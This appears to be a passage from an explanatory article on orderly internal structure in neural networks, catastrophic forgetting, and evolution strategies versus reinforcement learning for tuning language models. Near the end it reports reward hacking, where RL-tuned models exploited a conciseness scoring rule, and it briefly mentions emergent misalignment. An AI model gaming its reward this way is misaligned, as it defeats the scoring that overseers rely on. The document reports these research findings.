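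Gradient descent sometimes produces a partly orderly network instead of a patchwork. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of an evolved network, gave its connections new random weights and trained them with Adam. Some of the intermediate pictures became symmetric. They also took an ordinary trained network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, retraining it each time, until 343 of its 5,477 weights remained. This smaller network was also partly orderly. Three standard methods of shrinking networks to the same size did not produce this order, which also depended on having the right number of layers for the image.

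Do and colleagues measured order by changing each weight slightly and using an AI model to check whether the image still showed, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which it did. This is a rough measure, because it also counts weights that have almost no effect on the image.

Each of these networks learned to draw a single picture. A network that had to draw thousands of different skulls might find it easier to represent symmetry once than to store it thousands of times, and Kumar and colleagues list this as an open question. They do see signs of fracture in language models. GPT-3 could add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but got 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, as if it had separate methods for adding stationery and animals. GPT-4 answers both correctly, perhaps because it has a single method for adding, or perhaps because it has more separate methods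 that work. We can't tell which from its answers alone.

### What further training does to each kind of network

Changing one weight by hand is artificial, but further training changes weights all the time. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether orderly networks withstand these changes better. Catastrophic forgetting is when a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones.

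Their simplest example is the function *y* = |*x*|, whose graph is a V. A network built by hand can use one weight for the slope of both arms. If we train it only on positive inputs until the right arm has a slope of 1.1, the left arm becomes steeper too. When we train the right arm back to a slope of 1, the left arm also returns to its original slope. An ordinary trained network has no such link, so each round of training on the right can change the left arbitrarily, and the damage can build up.

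Lehman and Stanley repeated this cycle many times, both with the V and with images from Picbreeder. The orderly networks forgot substantially less than networks that had learned the same outputs by gradient descent. New networks rewarded during training for copying the orderly internals also forgot less. So the organisation itself protects a network from forgetting, and it can come from training as well as from evolution.

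Training can destroy this protection if it contradicts the network's organisation, for example by requiring a V with unequal arms, or if the target slope is too far from the current one.

Training an orderly network on some inputs also changes how it responds to others. In a symmetric network, for example, training on positive inputs changes the outputs for negative ones, which preserves the symmetry. People can predict this wider effect if they know how the network is organised. Otherwise, they may be as surprised as the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code changed a model's answers to unrelated questions.

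### Evolution strategies for language models

Researchers have recently applied a form of evolution to whole language models. The usual way to improve a model at a task with a checkable answer is reinforcement learning, which samples answers, scores them and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. PPO and GRPO are two common versions. An evolution strategy varies the weights instead. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, made *N* = 30 copies of a model in each round, added random noise ε*ₙ* to all the weights of each copy and scored its answers. They then updated the original weights θ by

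$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n,$$

where α is the learning rate and *Zₙ* is how far the copy's score was above or below the average. Noise that helped pulls the weights towards it, and noise that hurt pushes them away.

The comparison used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved. For reinforcement learning, it shows the best of three results (PPO and two settings of GRPO).

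| Model | Before tuning | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

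The evolution strategy outperformed reinforcement learning in every comparison, even though it used the same settings for every model while the team tuned the settings for each reinforcement-learning run. But Countdown is one narrow task, and it may suit evolution strategies because the model is scored only on its complete answer. Unlike an evolution strategy, reinforcement learning then has to assign credit for that score to individual tokens. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) more cautiously describes the evolution strategy's performance on reasoning tasks as comparable to GRPO's.

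Surprisingly, 30 random directions are enough for billions of weights, although few directions lie near the gradient even among 100. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* cites evidence that a trained model's loss curves in only a few directions during fine-tuning for a new task. If so, most random movement would do little harm to performance on the task, and small improvements could add up over many rounds.

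*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that evolution strategies change far more of a model's weights than GRPO does, and that the total change is orders of magnitude larger. It suggests that this drift from the original model is why the tuned models lose earlier abilities. According to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, the forgetting appeared in fairly small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, so larger ones may behave differently.

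Researchers also disagree about why GRPO forgets less. One explanation is that people usually combine it with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Another is that GRPO trains the model on answers the model has just produced, which may keep changes to the model small even without the penalty.

Evolution strategies may do better on a different kind of robustness, which is tolerance of small random changes to the weights. They score a set of weights by the average performance of noisy copies of it, and so favour weights that still work after such changes. Qiu, Gan and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment on a network of nearly 167,000 weights, in which an evolution strategy produced networks that withstood these changes better than those produced by a method that estimated the gradient at a single point. They use the same idea to explain why their tuned models were less prone to reward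 hacking, or scoring well in a way nobody intended. When they tuned models to give concise answers, the models tuned by reinforcement learning tended to exploit the scoring rule unless the researchers added a penalty, while those tuned by the evolution strategy didn't.
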